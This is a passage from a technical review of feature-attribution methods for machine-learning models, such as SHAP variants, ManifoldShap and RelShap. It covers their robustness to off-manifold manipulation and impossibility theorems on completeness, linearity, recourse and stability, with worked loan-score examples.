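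Yeh and colleagues tested robustness on the Adult data set of census records. A neural network predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, and its predictions depended on sex. They compared it with an altered network that behaved differently off the data manifold but made the same prediction for over 99 per cent of test cases. Between the two networks, the importance of sex fell sharply and became negative under baseline and interventional attribution. It fell by more than half under two estimates of conditional SHAP, but only slightly under Joint Baseline Shapley.

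The experiment estimated conditional SHAP in two ways, and both call for caution in interpreting the result. For the estimate that uses a surrogate, the experiment altered the surrogate rather than the model. This shows that a dishonest explainer can mislead an auditor, but not that exact conditional values are fragile. The other estimate used an approximate density, which may have given some weight to unrealistic hybrids.

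The same paper compares three methods on photographs from 50 ImageNet classes. The first two rows of the table show the area under a curve as the most important pixels are removed, averaged over 50 images (lower is better). The third row shows the rank correlation between the attributions of random sets of pixels and the drop in output when those pixels are removed (higher is better).

| Measure | Joint Baseline | Baseline | Conditional (surrogate) |
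|---|---|---|---|
| Removal, measured on f × p | 0.207 | 0.270 | 0.348 |
| Removal, measured on f | 0.549 | 0.504 | 0.556 |
| Rank correlation | 0.182 | 0.132 | 0.119 |

Joint Baseline Shapley performs best in the first comparison, which measures the quantity it was designed to explain, but plain baseline attribution does better at explaining the model's own output.

To estimate the density, Yeh and colleagues trained a classifier to tell real inputs from artificial ones. This took 74 seconds, compared with 2,976 for the surrogate. But each explanation took about 1,800 seconds with any of the methods, so the time saved is less than two explanations take. For images, they also set v(S) to zero whenever a coalition kept fewer than 80 per cent of the pixels, because such images have very low density. The attributions therefore depend only on how the model responds when at most 20 per cent of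 the pixels are missing.

### Discarding unrealistic hybrids

ManifoldShap keeps the model's output as it is and restricts where the method evaluates it. The analyst chooses a region Z that contains the input under explanation. The calculation draws absent features as interventional SHAP does, discards hybrids outside Z, and averages the outputs of the rest:

$$v_Z(S)=\frac{E\left[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\,\mathbf 1\{(x_S,X_{\bar S})\in Z\}\right]}{P\left((x_S,X_{\bar S})\in Z\right)}$$

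The attributions sum to f(x) minus the average output over real data in Z. Taufiq and colleagues also allow interventions that follow a causal graph of the features, but their experiments use the ordinary interventional distribution.

Z can be the set of inputs whose density exceeds a threshold ε, or the smallest region that holds a chosen share of the data, such as 99.9 per cent. It can also be defined by a classifier that separates real rows from altered ones. A kernel density estimate works when there are few features but needs far too much data when there are many. With 14 features, halving its mean squared error takes about 23 times as many rows, so Taufiq and colleagues suggest a variational autoencoder instead.

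They say the only extra computation is finding Z. In practice, the software must also draw more hybrids to replace those it discards. If 94 per cent of hybrids look unrealistic, as in the earlier check at correlation 0.999, it must draw about 17 for each one it keeps.

In the binary example, let Z contain only the two possible inputs. Keeping $x_2=1$ and drawing $X_1$ gives the hybrids (0, 1) and (1, 1), and ManifoldShap discards (0, 1), which is outside Z. So v({2}) = 1, as in the conditional calculation, and the attributions are again (1/4, 1/4). Here ManifoldShap satisfies efficiency and the support requirement but violates the dummy requirement.

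Taufiq and colleagues prove that an unused feature gets zero if Z is a box, meaning that each feature has its own range covering all of its real values. In the binary example, such a box must include (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the method becomes interventional SHAP and the support requirement fails instead. They defend giving credit to unused features when Z is not a box, using the same reasoning that motivates the support requirement. Another model could match f everywhere in Z and still depend on the feature outside it, and data from Z cannot distinguish the two models.

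ManifoldShap does not always give the conditional answer, nor one between the conditional and interventional answers. For the refused applicant's score:

| Method | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 20 | −10 |
| Conditional | 11 | −1 |
| ManifoldShap, Z = all four combinations | 20 | −10 |
| ManifoldShap, Z = the two most common combinations | 5 | 5 |

All four combinations of income and debt occur, so the first choice of Z discards nothing. The second choice keeps 80 per cent of the applicants. Within that region, knowing either her income or her debt is enough to know the other, so the two features share the 10 points equally. The one applicant who got a loan falls outside the region, so ManifoldShap can't explain that applicant's score. Keeping only 80 per cent is strict, but the example shows how much the results can depend on the threshold.

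### How well ManifoldShap holds up

Taufiq and colleagues call a value function subspace robust if, for a fixed T, any two models that differ by at most δ within a region have coalition values that differ by at most Tδ. ManifoldShap satisfies this with T = 1 for Z and for any larger region. Conditional SHAP fails whenever the region leaves out some real people. If the region holds 99.9 per cent of the data, changing the output by K for the other 0.1 per cent changes the average output by 0.001K, and K can be arbitrarily large. Conditional SHAP passes when the region covers every possible input, so its failure comes from rare inputs rather than impossible ones.

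ManifoldShap with a density threshold ε also satisfies strong T-robustness, with T = 1/ε, because it explains only inputs whose density is above ε.

Another theorem compares methods that average outputs over some distribution and are robust on Z. Among these, ManifoldShap's distribution is as close as possible to the interventional one in total variation, a standard measure of distance between distributions. But any other distribution confined to Z is equally close if it gives every part of Z at least as much probability as the interventional distribution does.

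The earlier test on the model $x_1$ at correlation 0.85 also included both compromises. On the unchanged model, ManifoldShap ranked the unused feature first for 4 per cent of points and the random-baseline version of Joint Baseline Shapley did so for about 20 per cent, compared with none for interventional SHAP and over 30 per cent for conditional SHAP. When the model was altered off the manifold, ManifoldShap did so for about 10 per cent of points, the lowest of the four, and interventional SHAP for over 50 per cent. ManifoldShap is therefore a useful compromise at this correlation, since it does slightly worse than interventional SHAP on the unchanged model but much better on the altered one.

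ManifoldShap also did well with more features. With 100, 200 and 500 features, all correlated at 0.9, it ranked the right feature first for more than 80 per cent of points, while interventional SHAP ranked a wrong one first for more than 90 per cent. The quality of the density estimate made little difference to ManifoldShap. In a test with 50 features, it was right for 79 to 81 per cent of points whether the density was estimated or exact. Joint Baseline Shapley was right for 13 per cent even with the exact density.

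Taufiq and colleagues concede that the compromise weakens as the correlation grows. A larger Z brings the attributions closer to the interventional ones but makes them less robust, and a smaller Z does the reverse. At correlation 0.99, where Z is a thin strip, ManifoldShap behaved much like conditional SHAP. The same happens with the model $h=4x_1-3x_2$ when its features are correlated at 0.999. If Z excludes the 1 per cent of real rows in which the features differ most, the attributions at (1, 1) are about (0.52, 0.48), close to the conditional answer and far from the interventional (4, −3). They no longer show that the two inputs push h in opposite directions and partly cancel.

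Another test used COMPAS, a data set on 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, with two artificial columns added that were correlated with race. The model's output depended only on race for realistic inputs, but the model behaved differently on unrealistic ones. For 500 defendants, interventional SHAP, conditional SHAP and Joint Baseline Shapley each ranked an artificial column first more often than race. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most defendants and an artificial column first for none. A second data set, on crime in American communities, gave a similar result.

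This is encouraging for audits, but the test favoured ManifoldShap, which used the same region that marked where the model's behaviour changed. A real auditor would not know that region. ManifoldShap also gave the artificial columns exactly zero, which suggests that Z was not the true data manifold. Only African American defendants had a 1 in either column, so with an exact Z those columns would have revealed race and received credit, as $x_2$ does in the binary example.

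### Using known rules instead of an estimated region

Sometimes the analyst knows which combinations of feature values are impossible. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) uses the rules of the source database to identify them. In its loan example, each age belongs to exactly one life stage. If Kernel SHAP keeps an age of 35 and takes the life stage from a 63-year-old, it runs the model on a 35-year-old classed as "older".

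RelShap collects such rules from the database design, the query that built the table, and patterns in the data. The rules can also specify permitted ranges and groups of yes-or-no columns in which only one may be 1. By default, the method draws absent features as interventional SHAP does, but only from completions that obey the rules. This is in effect ManifoldShap with a Z that the analyst can read and correct. For one rejected applicant, life stage had the largest attribution under Kernel SHAP, about 0.23. Under RelShap, its attribution was zero and age had the largest.

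Lee and colleagues then tested a model that depends only on whether someone is over 50, except on combinations that break the rule. Kernel SHAP broke the rule in 31.8 per cent of coalitions, ManifoldShap in 5.1 per cent, conditional SHAP in 4.8 per cent and RelShap in none. RelShap always ranked age first, while the other three methods ranked life stage first for some people.

Drawing ages from the whole population and keeping only those classed as "middle" gives exactly the distribution of age given that life stage. In this two-feature test, RelShap's definition is therefore the same as exact conditional SHAP, and its measured advantage over conditional SHAP reflects only the error of the conditional estimator. Under this definition, the two features also tie for anyone whose life stage already determines whether they are over 50, so age can always rank first only if ties count in its favour.

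An appendix to the paper describes a different calculation, in which age is drawn freely when only the life stage is known. In the binary example, RelShap's main definition gives (1/4, 1/4) for both the model $x_1$ and the model $x_2$, so it meets the support requirement but violates the dummy requirement. If the appendix's version lets $X_1$ determine $X_2$ but ignores the reverse, it gives (1/2, 0) for the model $x_1$ and (1/4, 1/4) for the model $x_2$, so it violates both requirements.

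Across nine data sets, ordinary estimators broke at least one dependency in an average of 64 to 74 per cent of coalitions. Enforcing the dependencies changed the top three features slightly less than replacing one of them would, so impossible hybrids do affect explanations in practice. However, only the synthetic tests have a known right answer, and Lee and colleagues did not run a user study.

The method takes little computing time. Extracting the rules took at most 12 seconds for seven of the nine data sets, and 99 and 483 seconds for the other two. The rules can also save time later, because coalitions that imply the same completions can share one calculation.

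RelShap's main limitation is that it handles strict rules but not ordinary correlation. In the loan data, every combination of income and debt occurs, so no rule links them and RelShap gives the interventional answer. Rules found in a small sample may also be accidental. An optional mode that traces rows back to their source records carries a similar risk. In the paper's example, only one applicant is 35, so knowing that age also reveals the applicant's employment and transactions. Exact matching has the same problem with unique values.

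### Attributing to groups of features

Grouping dependent features can remove the conflict, whereas restricting the hybrids only moves it elsewhere. The analyst treats the group as one player, which is either known or absent as a whole, so each hybrid takes all of the group's values from the same person.

If the groups are independent of one another, any coalition of groups is independent of the absent ones, so the interventional and conditional values are equal, by the same argument as for independent features. The group attributions satisfy the dummy requirement, the support requirement and efficiency together. In the binary example, the pair receives 1/2 under either model. For h, the group receives 1 at the input (1, 1), in place of the misleading 4 and −3.

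Grouping also saves computation. Fourteen features have 16,384 coalitions, but five groups have only 32.

Grouping features makes the explanation less detailed. Income and debt are correlated, so a strict rule would put them in one group and attribute all 10 points to it. The refused applicant would not learn whether her debt held her back. With many features, a chain of dependent pairs can also pull most of them into one large group. Miroshnikov and colleagues form groups using mutual information, which detects some kinds of dependence that correlation misses, but someone still has to decide how much dependence to tolerate. If the groups remain dependent, the same conflict arises between them.

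A group's attribution can also differ from the sum of its members' attributions. For the model $x_1x_2x_3$ at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, each feature receives 1/3 when treated separately, so the first two sum to 2/3. If those two form one player, the output depends equally on that player and $x_3$, and each receives 1/2. Analysts should therefore state whether they grouped the features before the calculation or added up the attributions afterwards.

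### Removing redundant inputs

Another option is to retrain the model with fewer inputs. If two columns are exact copies, dropping one loses no information, and the remaining column receives all the credit. This removes the conflict between those two columns because the model can no longer use one in place of the other.

For imperfect copies the loss is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose the outcome is $x_1+x_2$ plus noise, where both features are standard normal with correlation r. The best model using only $x_1$ is $(1+r)x_1$, and it loses a share (1 − r)/2 of the variance that the two features could explain together:

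| Correlation | Explainable variance lost | New coefficient of $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.5% | 1.99 |
| 0.9 | 5% | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 1.5 |

The reduced model's predictions are much worse for people who break the usual pattern, which the average loss does not show. At correlation 0.9, for example, the full model predicts 0 for someone at (1, −1), but the reduced model predicts 1.9. A developer should therefore check predictions for such people separately before dropping a feature.

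The new explanation can also mislead someone who wants to learn about the world. The coefficient of 1.9 includes the part of $x_2$'s effect that $x_1$ can predict, and the attribution assigns all of it to $x_1$. If the developer had kept $x_2$ instead, all the credit would have gone to $x_2$.

### Reporting both attributions

An analyst who must explain an existing model feature by feature can report both kinds of attribution. For the refused applicant's score:

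| Feature | Interventional | Conditional | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 11 | −9 |
| Debt | −10 | −1 | 9 |
| Sum | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The last column shows that the dependence between income and debt moves 9 points of credit from income to debt. In the binary example, the two results are (1/2, 0) and (1/4, 1/4). Together they show that the model uses $x_1$ and that $x_2$ carries information about $x_1$.

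This does not get around the conflict proof, since each column still violates one of the requirements. But it lets the reader see both effects instead of encountering one without realizing it.

The analyst has to run both calculations, including the conditional estimator, and errors in either will look like an effect of dependence. There is also little evidence about how people would use such a table. In the study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, participants saw only one kind of attribution at a time. Two sets of numbers may confuse some readers, and a bank or its critics could quote whichever set suits them. Selective quoting would be harder if the analyst stated in plain words which question each column answers before anyone computed the numbers.

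## Other properties that attribution methods cannot combine

Suppose the bank has settled on interventional SHAP and tells the refused applicant that her income contributed 20 points to her score. This doesn't tell her whether earning a little more would raise the score, though she could easily think it does. It would under the bank's formula, income minus debt, but interventional SHAP also assigns her income 20 points under other models that would lower her score if she earned more.

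### Equal attributions, opposite behaviour

Consider three models that use only income. As in the loan data, half the applicants earn 20 and half earn 60. With a single feature, efficiency alone fixes the attribution as the score minus the average score. For someone who earns 60, that is half the difference between the scores at 60 and at 20. Each model follows straight lines between these points:

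| Model | Score at 20 | Score at 50 | Score at 60 | Score at 70 | Attribution at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 20 |
| B | 20 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 20 |
| C | 100 | 50 | 60 | 70 | −20 |

A and B give income the same attribution, but near 60 a higher income raises the score under A and lowers it under B. A and C behave identically near 60, yet their attributions have opposite signs. The attribution depends on the score at 20, which can take any value regardless of how the model behaves near 60. If some applicants earned between 50 and 70, their scores would also enter the average, but a different score at 20 could offset their effect.

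In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim turn this construction into a theorem about methods with two properties:

- Completeness, which is another name for efficiency.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, $f_1(x_1)+\dots+f_d(x_d)$, then feature j gets the attribution it would get if $f_j$ were the whole model and feature j the only input.

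Together they imply that the attribution of feature j in such a sum is $f_j(x_j)-E[f_j(X_j)]$. Interventional SHAP has both properties. Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the input, also has both for sufficiently smooth models.

Now suppose someone must decide from the attributions alone whether a model behaves like A or like B near the input. They may use any rule, including one that tosses coins. The rule's specificity is its lowest probability of answering "A" over all models that behave like A there. Its sensitivity is its lowest probability of answering "B" over all models that behave like B. For every complete and linear method,

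$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Random guessing already achieves equality. If the rule returns "B" with probability q for an attribution of 20, it is right about model B with probability q and right about model A with probability 1 − q. These add up to 1, so the worst-case probabilities can't add up to more than 1. When there are more features, the proof uses models that ignore the additional ones. Completeness and linearity then give those features zero attribution, so the two models' full lists of attributions match.

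The theorem applies at any input and to any pair of local behaviours, provided that some background data lie outside the neighbourhood and the possible models include ones that combine the given behaviour nearby with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size can meet the second condition.

So a positive attribution does not show that raising the feature would raise the output, and a zero does not show that changing it would have no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues point to Liu and colleagues' study of cancer trials, which interpreted near-zero Shapley values as meaning that an eligibility rule had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival. That conclusion may be correct, but it needs evidence beyond the Shapley values.

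The paper's appendix defines SHAP by the interventional value function and leaves the conditional version to future work, though Bilodeau and colleagues expect similar results for it. The theorem does not automatically apply to conditional SHAP, because conditional SHAP lacks this kind of linearity when features are correlated. For the refused applicant's score, linearity and completeness require attributions of 20 for income and −10 for debt, but conditional SHAP gives 11 and −1.

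Conditional SHAP also fails on models A and B, because with a single feature it gives the same number as interventional SHAP. If debt is added to the explanation as an input that neither model uses, conditional SHAP gives the refused applicant 14 for income and 6 for debt under both models. The attributions must match because A and B give the same output for all ten applicants.

### Whether trained models behave this way

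The theorem describes the worst case, and the bank could reply that training would never produce a model like B. Nobody expects a score to rise steeply with income up to 50 and then fall. A limit that holds over all possible models may have little bearing on the ones people use.

Bilodeau and colleagues answer partly by calculating how often an attribution has the wrong sign. They consider the models $ax^2-x$, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, at the input x = 1. If x² averages between 1/2 and 1 over the background data, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs for at least 28 per cent of these models. The proof also assumes that x averages zero, which the statement omits. Without that condition, the share can be much lower. If x averages 0.8 and x² averages 0.7, it is only about 6 per cent, so the error rate depends heavily on the data even for models this simple.

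Their other answer is an experiment on trained networks. They used five tabular data sets (wine origin, credit approval, chess positions, protein location and the age of abalone) and three sets of images. For each they trained ten networks with different random seeds and explained 20 test inputs. They then moved one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range in either direction and recorded the output. This gave the right answers for two tasks:

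- Recourse: is the output higher on average when the feature goes up than when it goes down?
- Spurious features: does the output respond unusually strongly to the feature?

For recourse, they predicted "up" when the attribution exceeded a threshold. For spurious features, they predicted a strong response when the attribution's absolute value exceeded a threshold. They repeated this for 40 thresholds.

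SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. On the tabular data, three simpler methods sometimes did much better: the plain gradient; SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input; and LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs near the input. On images, every method performed close to random guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks trained on small tables are simple enough for the gradient to describe their behavior beyond the immediate surroundings of the input.

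The recourse result is less damaging to SHAP than it looks, because the prediction rule fails even for a linear model. One applicant in the loan data earns 20 and owes 25. Interventional SHAP attributes −20 to their income because it is 20 below the average, even though each extra thousand would raise the score by a point. For people spread evenly above and below the average, the sign of the attribution matches the sign of the coefficient half the time. Someone who knows the model is linear can recover the coefficient by dividing the attribution by the feature's difference from its average, here −20/(20 − 40) = 1. The rule for spurious features has a similar weakness, since a feature near its average gets a small attribution however strongly the output responds to it.

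Bilodeau and colleagues chose the recourse rule because other researchers interpret attributions this way. The experiment is therefore good evidence against that practice. It also answers the bank's reply as far as that practice is concerned, because the networks were trained in the ordinary way. It does not show that attributions are useless to someone who knows more about the model.

How informative a gradient is also depends on what one knows about the model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient reliably detects whether small enough changes matter. How small they must be depends on the model, which could be flat at an income of 60 and jump at 60.01, so the proposition requires a limit on how quickly the gradient can change. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) makes this kind of condition explicit. If the model could be any polynomial, its output and gradient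 at one point are uninformative, because some polynomial matches both and also fits any labels at any finite number of other points. The gradient is informative if the model's gradients are bounded and change smoothly.

### Asking the model directly

Someone who wants to know what happens near an input can run the model there. Bilodeau and colleagues work out how many runs this takes for ten features, such as ten pixels that hold a watermark, assuming that the output never changes by more than the largest change in any feature. The task is to tell a model that doesn't respond at all from one whose output can rise by 1 per cent when the features rise by up to 5 per cent. Their test runs the model at random points in that range and reports a response if the output rises at any of them. They calculate that the test needs roughly 20,000 runs to detect a response with more than 90 per cent probability,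 and that it gives no false alarms.

That figure applies when the inputs causing the response lie well inside the range. A random point then has a chance of $0.4^{10}$, or about 1 in 10,000, of landing close enough to reveal the response. If the output rises by 1 per cent only when all ten features go up by the full 5 per cent, the chance can fall to $0.2^{10}$, or about 1 in 10 million, and the test may need about 22 million runs.

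A regular grid avoids the problem. With three evenly spaced values per feature, every point in the range is close enough to a grid point that the search is certain to find any such response. This takes three runs for one feature and $3^{10}$ = 59,049 for ten. Exact interventional attributions for ten features with 100 background rows take about 100,000 runs, so the direct search need not take more runs than the explanation it replaces.

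The search's weak point is its assumed limit on how fast the output can change. Without such a limit, no finite number of runs can rule out a spike between the points tested, and these limits are hard to establish for a large network. The search also covers only increases in the ten features for this one input, so checking decreases would require a new search.

### Attributions and local slopes

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) proves that, in general, an attribution cannot both account for the whole score and describe how the model works near the input. The proof considers piecewise-linear models, which include many neural networks. These models divide the input space into regions and use a separate linear formula in each.

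Their two requirements are:

- Weak dependence: within a region, the attributions stay constant and depend only on that region's weights and constant term.
- Completeness: some fixed rule recovers the model's output from the input and the attributions. In a second version, the rule recovers the difference from a baseline's output and may also use the baseline's attributions.

This completeness is weaker than efficiency, which requires the rule to be a sum. The conflict is nearly immediate for SHAP, because its attributions sum to the score minus the average and so must change whenever the score does, even inside one region.

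In the general proof, a region's formula with d features has d weights and a constant term, but an attribution has only d entries. If the attributions vary continuously with the weights and the constant, two different formulas must share the same list of attributions, and no rule can recover the outputs of both from it. Without continuity, one could avoid this by interleaving the digits of two numbers and storing them as one. The conflict disappears for models without constant terms and, in the version with a baseline, when the input and the baseline lie in the same region.

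Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate the cost with a model of two inputs. It returns $x_1+3x_2$ when both are at most 1, $3x_1+x_2$ when both exceed 1, and 0 otherwise. The first three columns below come from their example, and the last follows from the Shapley formula with the same baseline, (0, 0):

| Input | Local weights | Integrated Gradients | Baseline Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | (3, 1) | (2.5, 3.5) | (3, 3) |
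| (2, 2) | (3, 1) | (4, 4) | (4, 4) |
| (4, 4) | (3, 1) | (10, 6) | (8, 8) |

At all three inputs, a small change in $x_1$ has three times the effect of the same change in $x_2$. Integrated Gradients ranks $x_2$ higher at the first input because its path from the baseline crosses the region where $x_2$ has the larger weight. Shapley values divide the credit equally because changing either feature alone from the baseline gives an output of zero. Neither answer is wrong as an account of why the output differs from the baseline's. Kumar and colleagues' objection to equal splits of a product, described earlier, rests on the same distinction between a feature's contribution to the output and the output's slope with respect to that feature.

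Srinivas and Fleuret satisfy both requirements by reporting more numbers. For many networks, the output equals the gradient times the input plus a contribution from each constant term inside the network, and they list all of these separately. For a large network, the list is far too long to read. They also combine its entries into images with one number per pixel, but these images are not guaranteed to satisfy both requirements.

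### Explanations that suggest a change

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, consider people who want a better decision and use the attributions as a direction in which to change their features. A method is recourse sensitive if moving in this direction leads to a sufficient improvement within the distance the person can move. If no change within that distance would be sufficient, the method may return any attributions. A method is robust if its attributions change continuously with the input, so that similar people get similar explanations. The robustness of ManifoldShap instead concerns changes to the model.

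The theorem has three main premises. The benefit must depend only on the model's outputs before and after the change. For some starting output, a different output must be good enough while the starting one is not. The person must be able to move along a line segment longer than the distance within reach. The theorem then shows that there is a continuous model for which no method is both recourse sensitive and robust.

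The model x² illustrates the idea of the proof. Suppose someone wants to raise the output by at least 1 and can change x by at most 2. Only a decrease works below −0.75, only an increase works above 0.75, and both work in between. The attribution must therefore be negative below −0.75 and positive above 0.75. If it is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between, where it indicates no change even though either change would work.

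SHAP does worse than this argument requires. If x has mean 0 and variance 1, its attribution is x² − 1, which is 3 at x = −2. Read as a direction, this positive value means that increasing x should raise the output, but every increase within reach lowers it.

Fokkema and colleagues also give a practical example in which a website accepts a profile picture only if the squared difference in brightness between the person and the background is large enough. For one rejected picture, the gradient methods assigned zero to every pixel and SHAP assigned every pixel a tiny negative value, although the website would have accepted the picture with a darker background.

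Some models allow both recourse and robustness. If the accepted inputs form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of them contains only accepted inputs, a method can provide both by pointing to the nearest accepted input. The bank's rule qualifies because it accepts everyone whose income minus debt is at least 40. For the refused applicant, the nearest accepted input has an income 2.5 higher and a debt 2.5 lower. Adding a quadratic term to a linear model can bring the conflict back. Where the conflict cannot be avoided, Fokkema and colleagues would keep recourse and give up robustness. They also suggest returning the set of all directions that provide recourse, which could change smoothly even when no single direction does.

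### One approximation for every purpose

The gradient measures how a model's output responds to very small changes in its input, while SHAP measures the effect of replacing whole feature values. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight popular methods, including Kernel SHAP, LIME and the gradient, all fit a simple model to the complex one over some set of altered inputs, called a neighbourhood. The methods differ in which neighbourhood they use and how they measure error.

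They prove that no explanation fits well in every neighbourhood. Each simple model of the permitted kind has a largest error over the whole input space. Let D be the smallest of these largest errors. Then every explanation, however accurate in its own neighbourhood, has an error of at least D somewhere in another. This follows almost directly from the definition of D, because each simple model has an error of at least D at some input, and one can choose a neighbourhood that contains that input.

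For example, the best straight-line approximation to x² between −1 and 1 is the constant 1/2, which is never off by more than 1/2. The tangent at 0.5 is nearly exact close to 0.5 but off by 2.25 at −1. If the complex model is itself a straight line, D is zero and the theorem imposes no constraint.

The theorem is close to a definition, so the accompanying experiment is more useful. Han and colleagues explained 100 test inputs for neural networks trained on tabular data about life expectancy and home loans. They then altered the features each method ranked lowest, since altering features that a good method ranks as unimportant should hardly affect the output. Kernel SHAP, LIME and three related methods did best when they replaced these features with zero, but the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when they added random noise instead.

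This helps explain the results of Bilodeau and colleagues. Their tasks moved one feature by at most a tenth of its range, which is close to the kind of change that gradients describe. A task that replaced whole values would have suited SHAP better. Their finding holds for small changes, but it doesn't show which method is better for other uses.

### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

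In a May 2026 preprint, Caraker and colleagues, three independent researchers, argue that no ranking of features by importance can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. A faithful ranking reflects the order of importance in the model, and a stable one doesn't change when the model is retrained. "Complete" has yet another meaning here, which is that the ranking orders every pair of features without ties.

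Suppose two features have opposite orders of importance in two equally good models. A complete ranking must put one feature above the other, and if it is also stable, it must use the same order for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them. The models $x_1$ and $x_2$ are such a pair when the two features have a correlation of 0.99.

Switching to conditional SHAP does not stop the order from flipping in this example. The formula for normal features gives a typical attribution of 0.51 for the feature the model uses and 0.50 for the other. These values are so close that reporting a tie would be more sensible than ranking the features, whereas interventional SHAP gives 1 and 0.

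The short argument assumes that equally good models disagree in this way, and whether they do depends on how they are trained. Caraker and colleagues need further assumptions to estimate the size of the disagreement. One is that a feature's importance is proportional to how often the model uses it, such as the number of times a set of trees splits on it. Another is that the first tree can make its first split on any feature in a correlated group. From these and similar assumptions, they derive that gradient-boosted trees overstate the dominant feature by a factor of $1/(1-\rho^2)$, where ρ is the correlation, or about 5 when ρ is 0.9. They adjusted the formula after comparing it with experiments. A computer has checked the proofs, which guards against logical errors but doesn't show that the assumptions hold for real models.

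Their survey of 77 public data sets found unstable rankings in 68 per cent. They call this a lower bound because the survey had only a 32 per cent chance of detecting instability at their 10 per cent threshold. That inference is sound only if the survey rarely flagged stable rankings as unstable. The result deserves some caution until others have repeated it.

Their remedy is to train at least 25 models, average the importance scores and report ties between features that the average can't separate. This suits a researcher who wants to know which features matter for a prediction problem. It is less suited to explaining why one particular model refused someone a loan, because the average includes at least 24 models that had no part in the decision.

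### How the proofs compare

The conflict between the dummy and support requirements and three of the results above rest on proofs of the same form. Each proof finds two models that one condition treats alike and another must separate:

| Two models | Treated alike by | Separated by |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ and $x_2$, when the features are always equal | the support requirement | the dummy requirement and efficiency |
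| A and B, which respond in opposite ways near the input | completeness and linearity | the question of what happens nearby |
| two linear formulas with the same list of attributions | weak dependence | recovery of the output |
| two equally good models that rank a pair in opposite orders | stability | faithfulness, if ties are ruled out |

The theorem in the second row limits what anyone can infer from the attributions of a complete and linear method, while the other three rows show that no method has all the listed properties. Completeness and linearity are compatible, since interventional SHAP has both, so Caraker and colleagues are wrong to write that Bilodeau and colleagues "prove that completeness and linearity cannot coexist".

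The remaining two theorems each use only one model. Fokkema and colleagues compare inputs that require opposite advice, then use continuity to show that the advice fails at a point between them. Han and colleagues keep the model and the explanation fixed and change the neighbourhood.

When a proof depends on two models that look alike, information that tells them apart removes the difficulty. One more run, at an income of 65, is enough to distinguish models A and B, because A returns 65 and B returns 55.
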